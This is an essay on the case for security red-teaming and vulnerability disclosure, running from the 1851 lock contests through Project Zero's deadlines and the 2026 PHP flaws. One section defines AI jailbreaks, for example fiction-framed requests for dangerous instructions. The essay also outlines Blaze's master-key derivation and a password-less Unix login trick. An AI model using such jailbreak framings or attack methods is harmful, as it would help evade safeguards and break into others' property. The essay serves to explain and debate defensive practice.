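# The "good guys being dangerous" argument: finding flaws before attackers do as the reason for security red-teaming

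## The argument and its terms

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, in order to protect it. Software companies do it to their own products, governments to their own networks, and AI developers to their models. The usual reason is that a flaw exists whether or not the defenders know about it, so they should look for it and fix it before an attacker finds it. For example, a guard who regularly checks the storeroom doors can find a broken lock and have it mended before a thief gets in. The reasoning is older than computers, and locksmiths in London were already quarrelling over it in 1851, but most of its vocabulary comes from software.

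A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that someone could use to cause harm. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change that removes or blocks a vulnerability. Someone can know about a vulnerability without having an exploit for it, just as a burglar can know that a lock is weak without having a tool that opens it, but people often confuse the two terms.

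### Five premises

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper of 2004, gave the argument a short form: better that vulnerabilities be "found and fixed by good guys" than "found and exploited by bad guys". Rescorla wrote the sentence down in order to test it against data, and ended up doubting that the effort paid. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The flaw exists before anyone looks for it.
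2. Someone hostile may find it.
3. The finder will not misuse it.
4. A repair will follow.
5. The search and the report do less harm than they prevent.

The safest of these claims is that the flaw already exists. Log4j is free software that other programs use to log their activity. In 2013 a community member submitted a feature that contained a serious flaw, and Log4j's developers accepted it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry, nobody reported the flaw to the developers until an engineer at Alibaba Cloud did on November 24, 2021. By then the feature was part of thousands of applications. The engineer's search did not create the flaw. Searching can still create something new, because a tester will often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

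Premise 2 is about a probability, and "may" doesn't specify how large it is. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and makers handle reported flaws, accepts both that adversaries can discover vulnerabilities whatever the defenders do and that many vulnerabilities might never be used in an attack. Attackers certainly find some flaws before defenders do. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Of those it identified in 2025, attackers had used 28.96% on or before the day of public disclosure, up from 23.6% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity cautioned that the count treats the publication of a catalogue number as the day of disclosure, and that some of these flaws had appeared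 in public advisories earlier. More importantly, the percentage covers only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't measure the chance that an attacker would ever have found a particular flaw that a red team found.

The finder's good faith has to include care as well as honesty, because an honest tester may still keep careless notes, and a list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. A repair also takes at least two parties, a maker who writes the patch and an owner who installs it. If either fails to act, reporting the flaw only means that one more person knows about it.

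Rescorla weighs the harms by comparing the costs of intrusions. Two things make this harder than the short form of the argument suggests. Rescorla's sentence sets a good finder against a bad one, but sometimes the real alternative is that nobody finds the flaw, and the search must then be justified against an alternative with no harm. Rescorla also points out that the sentence rests on two separate assertions: that good finders are better than bad ones, and that finding flaws raises the overall quality of software. The first assertion could be true and the second false, because fixing one flaw does little for software that has thousands of others.

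### Searching, telling the maker, telling the public

People use the argument to justify three different decisions: searching for flaws, telling the maker about them, and telling the public. *Disclosure Choices*, part of CERT/CC's guidance for people who handle flaws, separates the last two from the question of what to do about the flaw itself. It describes everyone involved as repeatedly asking what action to take, and who else needs to know what and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

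Suppose the caretaker of a block of 200 flats tries the front doors and finds that a strip of plastic opens every one. The caretaker calls the locksmith who fitted them, who needs six weeks to change all the locks. One resident is glad about the search and the call, but would be furious to find a notice on the street door explaining the trick. These reactions are consistent, because the resident accepts all five premises for the search and the call but thinks the fifth fails for the notice, since any burglar could read it six weeks before the last door was safe. A neighbour might want the notice because residents who know about the locks can put the chain on tonight. Both agree that caretakers should try doors, but they disagree about whether the notice would help residents more than burglars while the locks are being changed.

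In security, the neighbour's position is called *full disclosure*, which means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone without waiting for the maker. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the maker privately first and publishing after a patch or a deadline. CERT/CC also describes a partial kind, in which the public learns enough to protect itself but not how the attack works. The caretaker's version would be a notice asking residents to use their chains without saying why. Some finders tell nobody, hoping that attackers will not learn of the flaw. CERT/CC notes that it is hard to establish whether this works, because undisclosed flaws are by definition out of sight.

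So a person can accept searching for flaws and still reject reporting them, even to the maker. Conversely, a customer who finds a flaw by accident may well owe the maker a report without being entitled to look for more.

### The life of a vulnerability

Researchers have described life cycles for vulnerabilities since at least 2000. Rescorla's has six stages. The flaw first ships with the software (introduction), and somebody finds it (discovery). The few attackers who know about it use it before it is public (*private exploitation*). Somebody then publishes a description (disclosure), the maker issues a patch, and attackers in general begin to use the flaw (*public exploitation*).

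A flaw in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Controller, which manages the links between an organisation's sites, went through all six stages. The flaw (CVE-2026-20127) let a stranger skip the login and gain an administrator's powers by sending the controller a specially made request. It must have been introduced and discovered in 2023 or earlier, because Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, found traces of malicious activity going back at least that far. The private stage thus lasted about three years. Talos attributes the activity to a single, highly skilled group that it tracks as UAT-8616. Investigators think that the group, once inside, installed an older version of the software, used a second, older flaw to take full control, and then restored the original version.

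The flaw was disclosed and patched at nearly the same time in late February 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 5 p.m. on February 27 to install Cisco's updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). Widespread attempts to exploit the flaw followed within days, and the patch protected only the machines whose owners had installed it. The security firm watchTowr saw attempts from numerous addresses, with the largest spike on March 4, and its head of threat intelligence, Ryan Dewhurst, called the activity "internet-wide and growing" in SecurityWeek's *Recent Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Vulnerability Now Widely Exploited*.

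Three other flaws in the same product family show how an exploit makes a vulnerability more dangerous. Cisco also issued updates for them in February. In March a group called ZeroZenX Labs published working attack code, and Cisco Talos (2026) then saw attackers use the flaws on unpatched systems through March and April. The attackers included several groups unconnected with UAT-8616. Rescorla cites an older study by Browne and colleagues that found the same pattern, with intrusions staying fairly rare while attackers have only a description of a flaw and rising steeply once tools are available.

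For most of the time it existed, the controller flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the maker has not yet had a chance to patch. Some sources use the term more broadly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated methods for repairing vulnerabilities, applies it until a patch is released, which would include a flaw that the maker has known about for a year and neglected.

The order of the stages can vary. In Rescorla's account, if a "white hat" (a researcher with no interest in using the flaw) finds it, there is no private exploitation. The patch and description usually appear together, and attacks begin only then. If a "black hat" finds it, a private stage comes first, as it did at Cisco. The benefit of friendly discovery, on this account, is that it removes the private stage, though the public stage happens either way. Log4j fits neither case. The engineer reported the flaw privately, but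 another party made it public while the maintainers were still working on a fix, so neither attackers nor defenders had a head start.

Nobody can tell from the public record how typical any of these courses is. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered machine-readable evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. They could date the disclosure for 98% of them and a patch for 15.7%, but they could not date when the vendor learned of the flaw for any of them. They also could not date when any flaw was introduced, because vendors list the affected versions rather than the date. Exploitation dates are among the most common, but most of them are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack. Arguments based on how long private exploitation lasts, or on who found a flaw first, therefore rely on the minority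 of cases that someone investigated by hand.

### What a red team does

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. In the tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). American Cold War simulations kept the convention, with red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. The *red team* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines such a team as a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attack on an organisation. An intruder without that authority is not a red team, even if well-intentioned. The team's purpose is to improve the organisation's security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, the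 "blue team".

In a design review, the reviewer of a lock studies the drawing and judges whether a lock made to it would hold. A red team takes tools to the actual door, and may find that the lock is excellent but the spare key is under the mat. A review can catch a mistake before anything is built, while an attack shows how the parts behave together in the hands of real people. A failed attack proves little, though, because a team that doesn't get in after two weeks might have succeeded with more time. Red-teaming also differs from a compliance inspection. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), cite earlier work by Wood and Duggan, who warned that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one will share less about where the weak points are.

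Majumdar and colleagues would draw a less firm line between red-teaming and design review. In their view, red-teaming began as a way of questioning assumptions, including whether a project should go ahead at all, and teams that only attack what already exists have kept the smaller part of it. Their account of the history is plausible. But the argument from the lock is about flaws in existing things that a thief could reach, so the narrower sense of red-teaming is the relevant one.

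### Red-teaming an AI model

A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop an AI model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers may train the model to refuse certain requests, for instance, or filter its inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is one or more inputs that get the model to act against its safeguards, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as a scene in a novel. Much red-teaming of models consists of looking for jailbreaks before attackers find them.

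The term "red-teaming" is now used well beyond security. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. A model that gives an ordinary user a bigoted answer has failed even though no attacker was involved. Premise 2 is therefore not a reason to test for such failures, though there may be other excellent reasons to do so.

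Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises on AI models and found no agreement on what red-teaming was for or how to do it. Some teams consisted of hand-picked experts, some of crowd workers or visitors to an event, and some of other language models. The choice of testers affected which flaws were found. Testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and risks that took more effort to probe could go untested.

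Red teams also vary in what they test. Most people use a model as part of a product that also contains ordinary software. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that teams should test the whole product, because an attacker will go for its weakest part, whether or not that is the model. AI and cybersecurity red teams have so far mostly worked separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming, in which none of the 69 described a team attacking an AI component. They also think teams should be more cautious about disclosing AI flaws than most software flaws, since many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix.

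## The case for publishing flaws openly

Supporters of publishing flaws openly give four reasons: attackers already know the flaws, vendors will hurry to fix them only if embarrassed, users who know about them can protect themselves, and engineers who study them will build better systems. Most of these arguments were in print about locks by 1853, two years after an American picked the two most trusted locks in England.

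### The lock contest of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition to represent Day & Newell, an American lock-making firm. He told a party of scientific men in the Crystal Palace that all British locks were easy to pick, and opened a Chubb "detector" lock in front of them in a few minutes. Some people who had not been there questioned whether the trial was fair. Hobbs then invited Chubb & Son to watch him attack one of its locks on the door of a strong-room in Westminster, but nobody from the firm came. On July 22, before eleven witnesses, he opened the lock in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven, without damaging it.

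The lock had six tumblers, levers that block the bolt until the right key lifts each to its proper height. Hobbs put steady pressure on the bolt, as if to force it back, which made one tumbler bind more than the rest. He felt for that tumbler and raised it until it came free. Another then began to bind, and he repeated the process until the bolt slid back. He never set off Chubb's detector, which was meant to catch any tumbler a picker lifted too high and so alert the owner to the attempt.

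His second target was a harder lock, a padlock that Bramah & Co. had displayed for decades in its Piccadilly window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Three arbitrators had the lock fixed between boards so that Hobbs could reach only the keyhole, sealed up the key, and gave him 30 days. He opened it in 51 hours, spread over 16 days. The lock had 18 sliders, and he found the right position of each with a steel needle and recorded it on a strip of brass. The arbitrators then tried the real key, found that it still worked, and awarded him the money.

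Bramah paid but complained that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that he had screwed part of his apparatus to the surrounding wood, which a burglar could hardly do to an iron door without someone noticing. When Bramah's workmen took the lock apart, they found it inferior to the firm's current ones, with sliders of iron instead of steel and a keyhole three times too large. The firm then put an improved lock in the window with a new challenge. Chubb also disputed its defeat, but brought out three new designs. One had a revolving curtain that closed the keyhole as soon as anything turned inside it, so a picker could not work several tools at once.

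### What the rogues knew

During the contest *The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to people who ought not to have it. The best-known answer, from Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), is that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". People usually credit the line to Hobbs alone, but according to the preface, Hobbs supplied material, George Dodd put it together and searched for more, and the editor, Charles Tomlinson, revised the result and added details. Hobbs then corrected each printed sheet and met Tomlinson to settle the changes. Hobbs certainly approved the passage, but any of the three could have written it.

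Hobbs and Dodd argue that if a lock is weak, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit it, so honest people need to know too. They compare the recent exposure of how London dairies adulterated milk. Timid readers had feared that it would teach milkmen how to do it, but milkmen already knew, and only their customers learned anything. They add that discussion "stimulates curiosity, and the curiosity stimulates invention". Edward Cowper, a professor at King's College who had been one of the Bramah arbitrators, had urged Tomlinson to expose the defects for much the same reason.

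*The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of these contests, gives good grounds for doubting that burglars already knew how to pick good locks. Hobbs's method of feeling for the binding part seems to have been almost unknown in Britain, although somebody had apparently tried it on the Bramah lock in 1817. The safe-maker George Price made many enquiries in the 1850s but found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. So burglars probably did not know the method before 1851, and they did not take it up afterwards, despite enormous publicity. *The Times* was wrong about the danger, but the treatise's confident claim about what burglars knew also looks wrong.

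The publicity produced better locks but did much less to protect what was in the safes. Inventors filed many patents in the 1850s, several of them designed to counter Hobbs's method. Thieves, however, had easier ways in than through the lock. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller's shop in Cornhill by hammering wedges into the frame of the safe until they could wrench the door open. Churchill argues that the contests, which usually left only the keyhole exposed, had kept makers busy with locks while they neglected safes.

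Even the treatise left out some details. Its chapter on new locks describes one by Edmund Denison. A footnote mentions that a dexterous thief with occasional access to the open lock might make a false key, but omits the method "for obvious reasons".

### Secret keys and public designs

Cryptographers made the same idea a rule. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause its users no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users choose, has to stay secret. An army can change a key in an afternoon, but it can't easily replace a design built into thousands of machines, which the enemy can learn by capturing just one.

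The principle also explains why cryptographers trust a system that has survived open attack. Almost no cipher in practical use has been proved safe from every efficient attack, so confidence in a cipher has to come from failed attempts to break it by skilled people who knew the design. The designer's own failure is weak evidence, because someone who overlooked a weakness while designing a system is likely to overlook it again while testing. After the contest, Bramah told a newspaper that its lock was impregnable and that "we cannot open it ourselves", but the firm could sincerely have said the same a year earlier. AES, the cipher that protects much of today's internet traffic, came out of a public competition in which rival teams tried to break each other's entries.

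Publishing a design allows outsiders to examine it but doesn't ensure that they will. Log4j's code was open to everybody for the eight years that its flaw went unreported. Kerckhoffs's principle is also limited because it is advice to designers. A system that follows it loses no security when its design becomes public. Publishing a serious flaw in a system already in use may do a great deal of damage, and the principle doesn't cover whether to do so before a repair is ready.

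### Blaze and the locksmiths

A century and a half after Hobbs, the computer scientist Blaze published an attack on the locks found in offices, schools and blocks of flats, where each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks* (Blaze, 2003) used the methods of code-breaking to show that anyone with one lock and its ordinary key could work out the master. Most pins in such a lock let it turn at two heights, one for the ordinary key and one for the master. The attacker copies the ordinary key but leaves one position uncut, then files that position down a step at a time, trying the lock at each step. If the lock turns at a height other than the ordinary key's, that height belongs to the master. The attacker then repeats the process for each remaining position. According to Blaze's fact sheet, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*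 (2003), the attack takes a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and typically fewer than fifty tries.

Blaze, who worked at AT&T Labs, first shared the details quietly with the lock trade, the police and security researchers for some months. He published once there was evidence that the method was circulating among criminals. *The New York Times* ran the story, and locksmiths sent him many angry letters. Most of them, he reported in *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, supported the first complaint, writing to a security mailing list that the techniques were over a hundred years old and taught in the trade's own courses (Darlington, 2003). He recalled locksmiths at a convention in Las Vegas working out their hotel's master key from four or five guests'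 keys.

Blaze thought the two complaints contradicted each other. They are consistent if "everyone" means every locksmith, since burglars may not know a method that is familiar in the trade. But that reading makes the trade look worse. By Blaze's account, it had known of the weakness for more than fifty years without warning its customers, who kept buying the weaker locks while designs that resisted the attack failed in the market because buyers did not know why they were better. He compared the reaction to a story the physicist Richard Feynman told about Los Alamos. After Feynman showed officials how easily the laboratory's safes opened, they sent staff a memo telling them to keep him away from their safes.

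Blaze acknowledges in his fact sheet that no fix short of giving up master keys was both simple and completely effective. A university choosing locks for a new building could use the warning immediately, but a student in an old building could do little more than ask for different locks.

### Breaking into one's own site

By then the argument had been running among computer specialists for about ten years. In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, published in December 1993, Farmer and Venema told Unix administrators to look at their own machines as an intruder would, and gave commands they could type to do so. In one example, a machine shares a guest user's files with the whole internet. The intruder connects to them, adds a one-line file naming a computer to be trusted, and logs in without a password.

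Farmer and Venema had evidence that attackers were using such methods. An intruder who had broken into one of their systems was working through a list of 656 commercial machines, looking for password files that were easy to steal. Twenty-four of the machines had such a file. A freely available guessing program recovered 259 of the 1,594 passwords in those files within a few days.

Farmer and Venema were also more candid than the Victorian treatise. They accepted that some of their material was almost certainly new to aspiring intruders, and that some intruders would use it. They published because they thought that far more sites were insecure through the ignorance of busy administrators, and that intruders already shared what they knew with each other. This form of the argument depends on weighing what some attackers will learn against what a much larger number of defenders will learn.

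The program promised in the paper, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), automatically probed the machines on a network and listed the weaknesses it found, with a tutorial on repairing each. According to a schedule reproduced in *Summary*, a post to a mailing list for administrators of Sun computers, selected experts got it in February 1995. The public got it on April 5. Brown (1995) reported in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* that an industry newspaper likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, dismissed him over the planned release, though he described the parting as mutual.

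Every flaw on SATAN's list was already public. But as Brown explained, the information had been hard to find and collate, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look. SATAN put it within reach of anyone who could run Unix, including novice intruders, so the argument that "attackers already know" was true only of experts. Farmer and Venema took some account of this by having SATAN report weaknesses without exploiting them. In the announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995), they called SATAN a "two-edged sword" and said they had more intrusive tools that they would not give away.

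Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) made fun of the panic in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* and reported that the internet had survived. Two days was a short test, and Klaus had written a competing scanner. Still, the security industry soon accepted such tools, and by 2001 companies were selling programs much like SATAN as ordinary security products.

### Full disclosure

Klaus's post went to Bugtraq, a public mailing list where researchers described flaws, often with working code. The list became the main forum of the full disclosure movement. The security writer Bruce Schneier set out the movement's case most fully in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001), starting with how software makers behaved. In the early years, researchers who found a flaw told the maker privately. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, which would publish nothing until there was a fix. Makers therefore had no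 reason to hurry. Some left flaws unfixed for years, and some threatened the researchers who had reported them.

Schneier gave an economic explanation in a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He described flaws as largely an externality, a cost that falls on users instead of the company that could prevent it. The cost reaches the maker only as bad publicity, so researchers have to create it. He wrote that vague announcements did not work because makers denied that the flaw existed, and that when researchers published a description without code, makers called the flaw "theoretical". Schneier took part in the events he describes, and he gives no figures on how quickly makers issued patches before and after the change, though later researchers have measured this.

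Besides leading to a patch, publishing a flaw lets users judge the product. Schneier's example was a flaw that the researcher Niels Ferguson found in Intel's system for encrypting digital video. Ferguson withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law, while Intel maintained that its system was secure. Prospective buyers could only decide whom to believe, and other designers could not learn from a mistake that nobody was allowed to describe.

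Schneier's position was milder than the name "full disclosure" suggests. He wanted researchers to give the maker a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set, which is strictly a form of coordinated disclosure with a short deadline. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control, and he thought it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to hand out attack tools that anyone could use. By 2007 he accepted that private reporting had become normal and called it a good idea, but only because makers knew that publication would follow if they did nothing.

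### Culp's objection

The *Crypto-Gram* essay was a reply to Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) had blamed the movement for a year of computer worms (programs that spread between machines by themselves), naming Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. All five used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and their writers had copied the published techniques, in some cases down to the file names and the exploit code.

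Culp then disputed the benefits that supporters claimed. He argued that administrators don't need to know how an attack works to use a patch, any more than someone with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. He also said that publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves. Patches for the flaws had been available before the worms, in some cases for as much as a year, but few people had installed them. Supporters claimed that publication put pressure on makers, but he warned that if openness always led to attacks, makers would find other ways to protect their customers. He wanted researchers to tell the maker, wait for the patch, and then publish which products were affected, how serious the flaw was and what users should do.

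The Code Red worm is a good test of the dispute. The security company eEye found the flaw in Microsoft's web server software and published a detailed advisory on June 18, 2001, the day the patch came out. The worm appeared in July. One research firm estimated the clean-up cost at $2 billion. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, Smith (2001) told Bugtraq that he thought the figure was hype, but that even a hundredth of it would be $20 million, and asked whether eEye had needed to publish full details. Marc Maiffret of eEye told NewsFactor that the advisory was not a blueprint and had made no difference to attackers, who had the same tools for finding flaws as eEye did. Maiffret was defending his own company, and Culp's account of copied exploit code in some of the worms is hard to reconcile with the idea that published details never help attackers. But eEye had waited for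 the patch, and Smith's complaint was about the amount of detail, which telling Microsoft first would not have resolved.

Other replies to Culp were angrier and mostly missed this point. Raymond (2001), in *If you can't stand the heat*, blamed Microsoft's engineering for Code Red, Lion and Nimda, and argued that public review of source code was the only reliable way to check security software. Yet Lion attacked Linux, whose code was public. *Those Pesky Whistle Blowers* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2002) described a bank manager who leaves the vault unlocked and blames the man who told the newspapers. The story makes a fair point about responsibility, but in it dozens of people open the vault the day after the news appears, which is what Culp was complaining about. Culp had compared publishing flaws to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there was a fire. The flaw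 did exist before anyone announced it, but it is less clear that attacks had already begun.

### If attackers do not already know

Schneier pictured the danger from a flaw as a curve over time and called the area under it the *window of exposure*. Publishing the flaw raises the curve, because more attackers learn of it, but shortens it if the maker repairs the flaw sooner. Suppose, for example, that a few attackers secretly know of a flaw and do 1 unit of harm a week, and that without publication the maker would take 100 weeks to repair it. The total harm is 100 units. If publication raises the harm to 10 units a week but brings a repair in four weeks, the total is 40 units, so publishing is clearly better.

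If the finder cannot tell whether attackers have the flaw and puts the chance at *p*, the expected harm is 100*p* from keeping quiet and 40 from publishing, so publishing is better only if *p* is above 0.4. If no attacker has the flaw or would find it before the repair, publication causes all 40 units of harm. The result depends just as much on how quickly the maker responds. If the maker responds to a private report within eight weeks, the expected harm from waiting falls to 8*p*, and publishing at once is worse even if attackers certainly have the flaw. This calculation leaves out attacks on machines that nobody patches and the harm avoided when publication leads users to protect themselves.

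If attackers do not already know about a flaw, publication may still be needed to put pressure on makers, but only on those who would otherwise do nothing, and a credible threat to publish may be enough to move them. Helping users protect themselves becomes a weaker reason to publish, because they have no attack to protect themselves from until the flaw is published. It still counts if attackers may find the flaw later and users can do something useful, such as switching off a feature. As Culp argued, users usually need only a warning for that, not instructions for the attack. Designers can learn from the flaw whether or not attackers know about it, but this benefit can usually wait until the flaw is repaired, since a locksmith could learn as much from Hobbs's method in 1853 as in 1851.

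Blaze's locks are a harder case because no repair was coming, so there was no natural point at which to stop waiting and publish. With each further year of silence, more owners would have fitted their buildings with the weaker design, though they might have chosen differently had they known. The people already living behind such locks had the most to lose from publication, and many of them had no say in which locks were used.

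## The case for telling the maker first

Blaze had no simple repair to offer building owners, but a software maker can usually write a patch and send it to every customer. Coordinated disclosure relies on this, because users can then have the patch before most attackers hear of the flaw. A deadline gives the maker time to write the patch but doesn't let it block publication.

### How the deadline developed

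CERT/CC opened in late 1988, shortly after the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the internet. At first, it waited for a fix before publishing a flaw, however long that took, which drove many people who found flaws to Bugtraq, a public mailing list.

In 2000 a researcher who wrote as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that other finders could adopt. It gave the maker five working days to answer a report. A maker who answered and stayed in touch could expect help reproducing the flaw and a reasonable delay before publication, but one who went silent could expect the finder to publish. A maker who was slow to fix the flaw could therefore put off publication for a long time by continuing to reply. Later that year CERT/CC said it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, even without a patch.

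Google's researchers continued to let makers choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. Google set up the Project Zero team in 2014 to find zero-days in widely used products, both its own and other companies', and the team has used a 90-day disclosure deadline from the start. Google (2015) defended the deadline by arguing that attackers invest far more in looking for flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already know about the flaws the team finds in prominent products.

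The deadline soon caused quarrels. Project Zero published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed it, and in February 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for makers who had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. For the first five years, the policy's main aim was faster patches, according to Willis (2020), who managed the team. From 2021, when a patch arrived in time, the team also waited another 30 days before publishing the flaw so that users could install the patch, a rule known as "90+30".

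In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) presented this as a trial. It was aimed at companies that build other people's code into their own products and often don't learn of a fix until long after it exists.

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero replaced these rules with a simpler and stricter one. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not there was a patch, with the period shrinking to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The table shows the effect on two example patch dates from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

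| Rule and starting date | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021) | published day 77 | published day 113 | published day 90 |
| Full 90 (November 13, 2026) | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| Full 60 (February 2, 2027) | day 60 | day 60 | day 60 |
| Full 30 (January 3, 2028) | day 30 | day 30 | day 30 |

Under Full 90, customers of the quicker maker have 43 days, instead of 30, to install the patch before the details appear, and customers of the slower maker have seven. Under Full 60, the slower maker's patch would arrive 23 days after the details appear.

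Silvanovich gives AI as the reason. Attackers now find flaws faster, and they can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the extra 30 days offered little secrecy. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one. The new rule is simple enough to automate. Writing for the Linux company Red Hat a few weeks earlier, Fox (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*. Fox argued that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other.

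### What a deadline changes

Schneier thought makers would not hurry without bad publicity, and a deadline sets a date for that publicity. It also protects the finder, who can answer a maker's request for another month by pointing to a rule that applies to everyone.

The threat to publish has to be believable, but publishing an unpatched flaw exposes the users the finder wants to protect, so a maker might reasonably bet that the finder will relent. By its own count, Project Zero extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Of 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and the team published the other 60 without a patch. About one fix in eight arrived during the grace period, which suggests that makers do work to the deadline.

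It is harder to say whether deadlines make software safer overall. Project Zero reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its updates, but it chose these examples itself. It also acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

Project Zero long maintained that publishing a few unpatched flaws made no real difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually described one flaw in a chain, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have managed without the report. That argument was good when writing an exploit took weeks of expert work, but it is weaker now, as Silvanovich seems to accept. The team is shortening its deadline in stages partly because makers warned that a sudden change would expose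 unfixed flaws to attackers. The makers also warned that a company that cannot meet a deadline may stop trying.

### A quiet case and a loud one

Most cases attract little notice. *5 Linux kernel ksmbd vulnerabilities* (daniel, 2024), a summary posted to a public mailing list, describes two flaws in ksmbd, the part of Linux that shares files over a network. Linux's developers received reports of the flaws on January 11, 2024, and repaired versions came out later that month. The details followed on February 23, after users had had about four weeks to update.

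The PHP flaws of 2026 tested the same steps much more severely. PHP is an open-source language that runs about 70% of websites, and the two flaws had been in it for more than a decade. One could arise when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, as the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explained. Under certain conditions, a stranger could run programs on the server.

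In August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP. Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported that flaw and a second one. OpenAI and others checked the findings. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes how everyone involved then tried to keep the flaws quiet until patches were ready.

The people who maintain PHP's code led the repair. Over about two months, companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections that could block attacks on sites still waiting for the patch, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

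On October 17 Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details then leaked a day before the planned release. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, of breaking the embargo by shipping fixes early. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) thought those reports did not hold up. Even if they did, an early fix protects one company's customers but lets attackers study it before everyone else has a patch.

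The maintainers released the patches and the technical details together on October 21, so users had no time to install the patches before the details were public. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attack attempts began shortly afterwards. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline.

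Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that by October 30 it was clear the world had largely escaped a wave of mass website hacks. The two months of preparation probably helped, though nobody can say how much. The case also raises a difficulty for Project Zero's plan to give makers 30 days from 2028, because this repair took much longer even with several large companies helping.

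### Paying and protecting the finder

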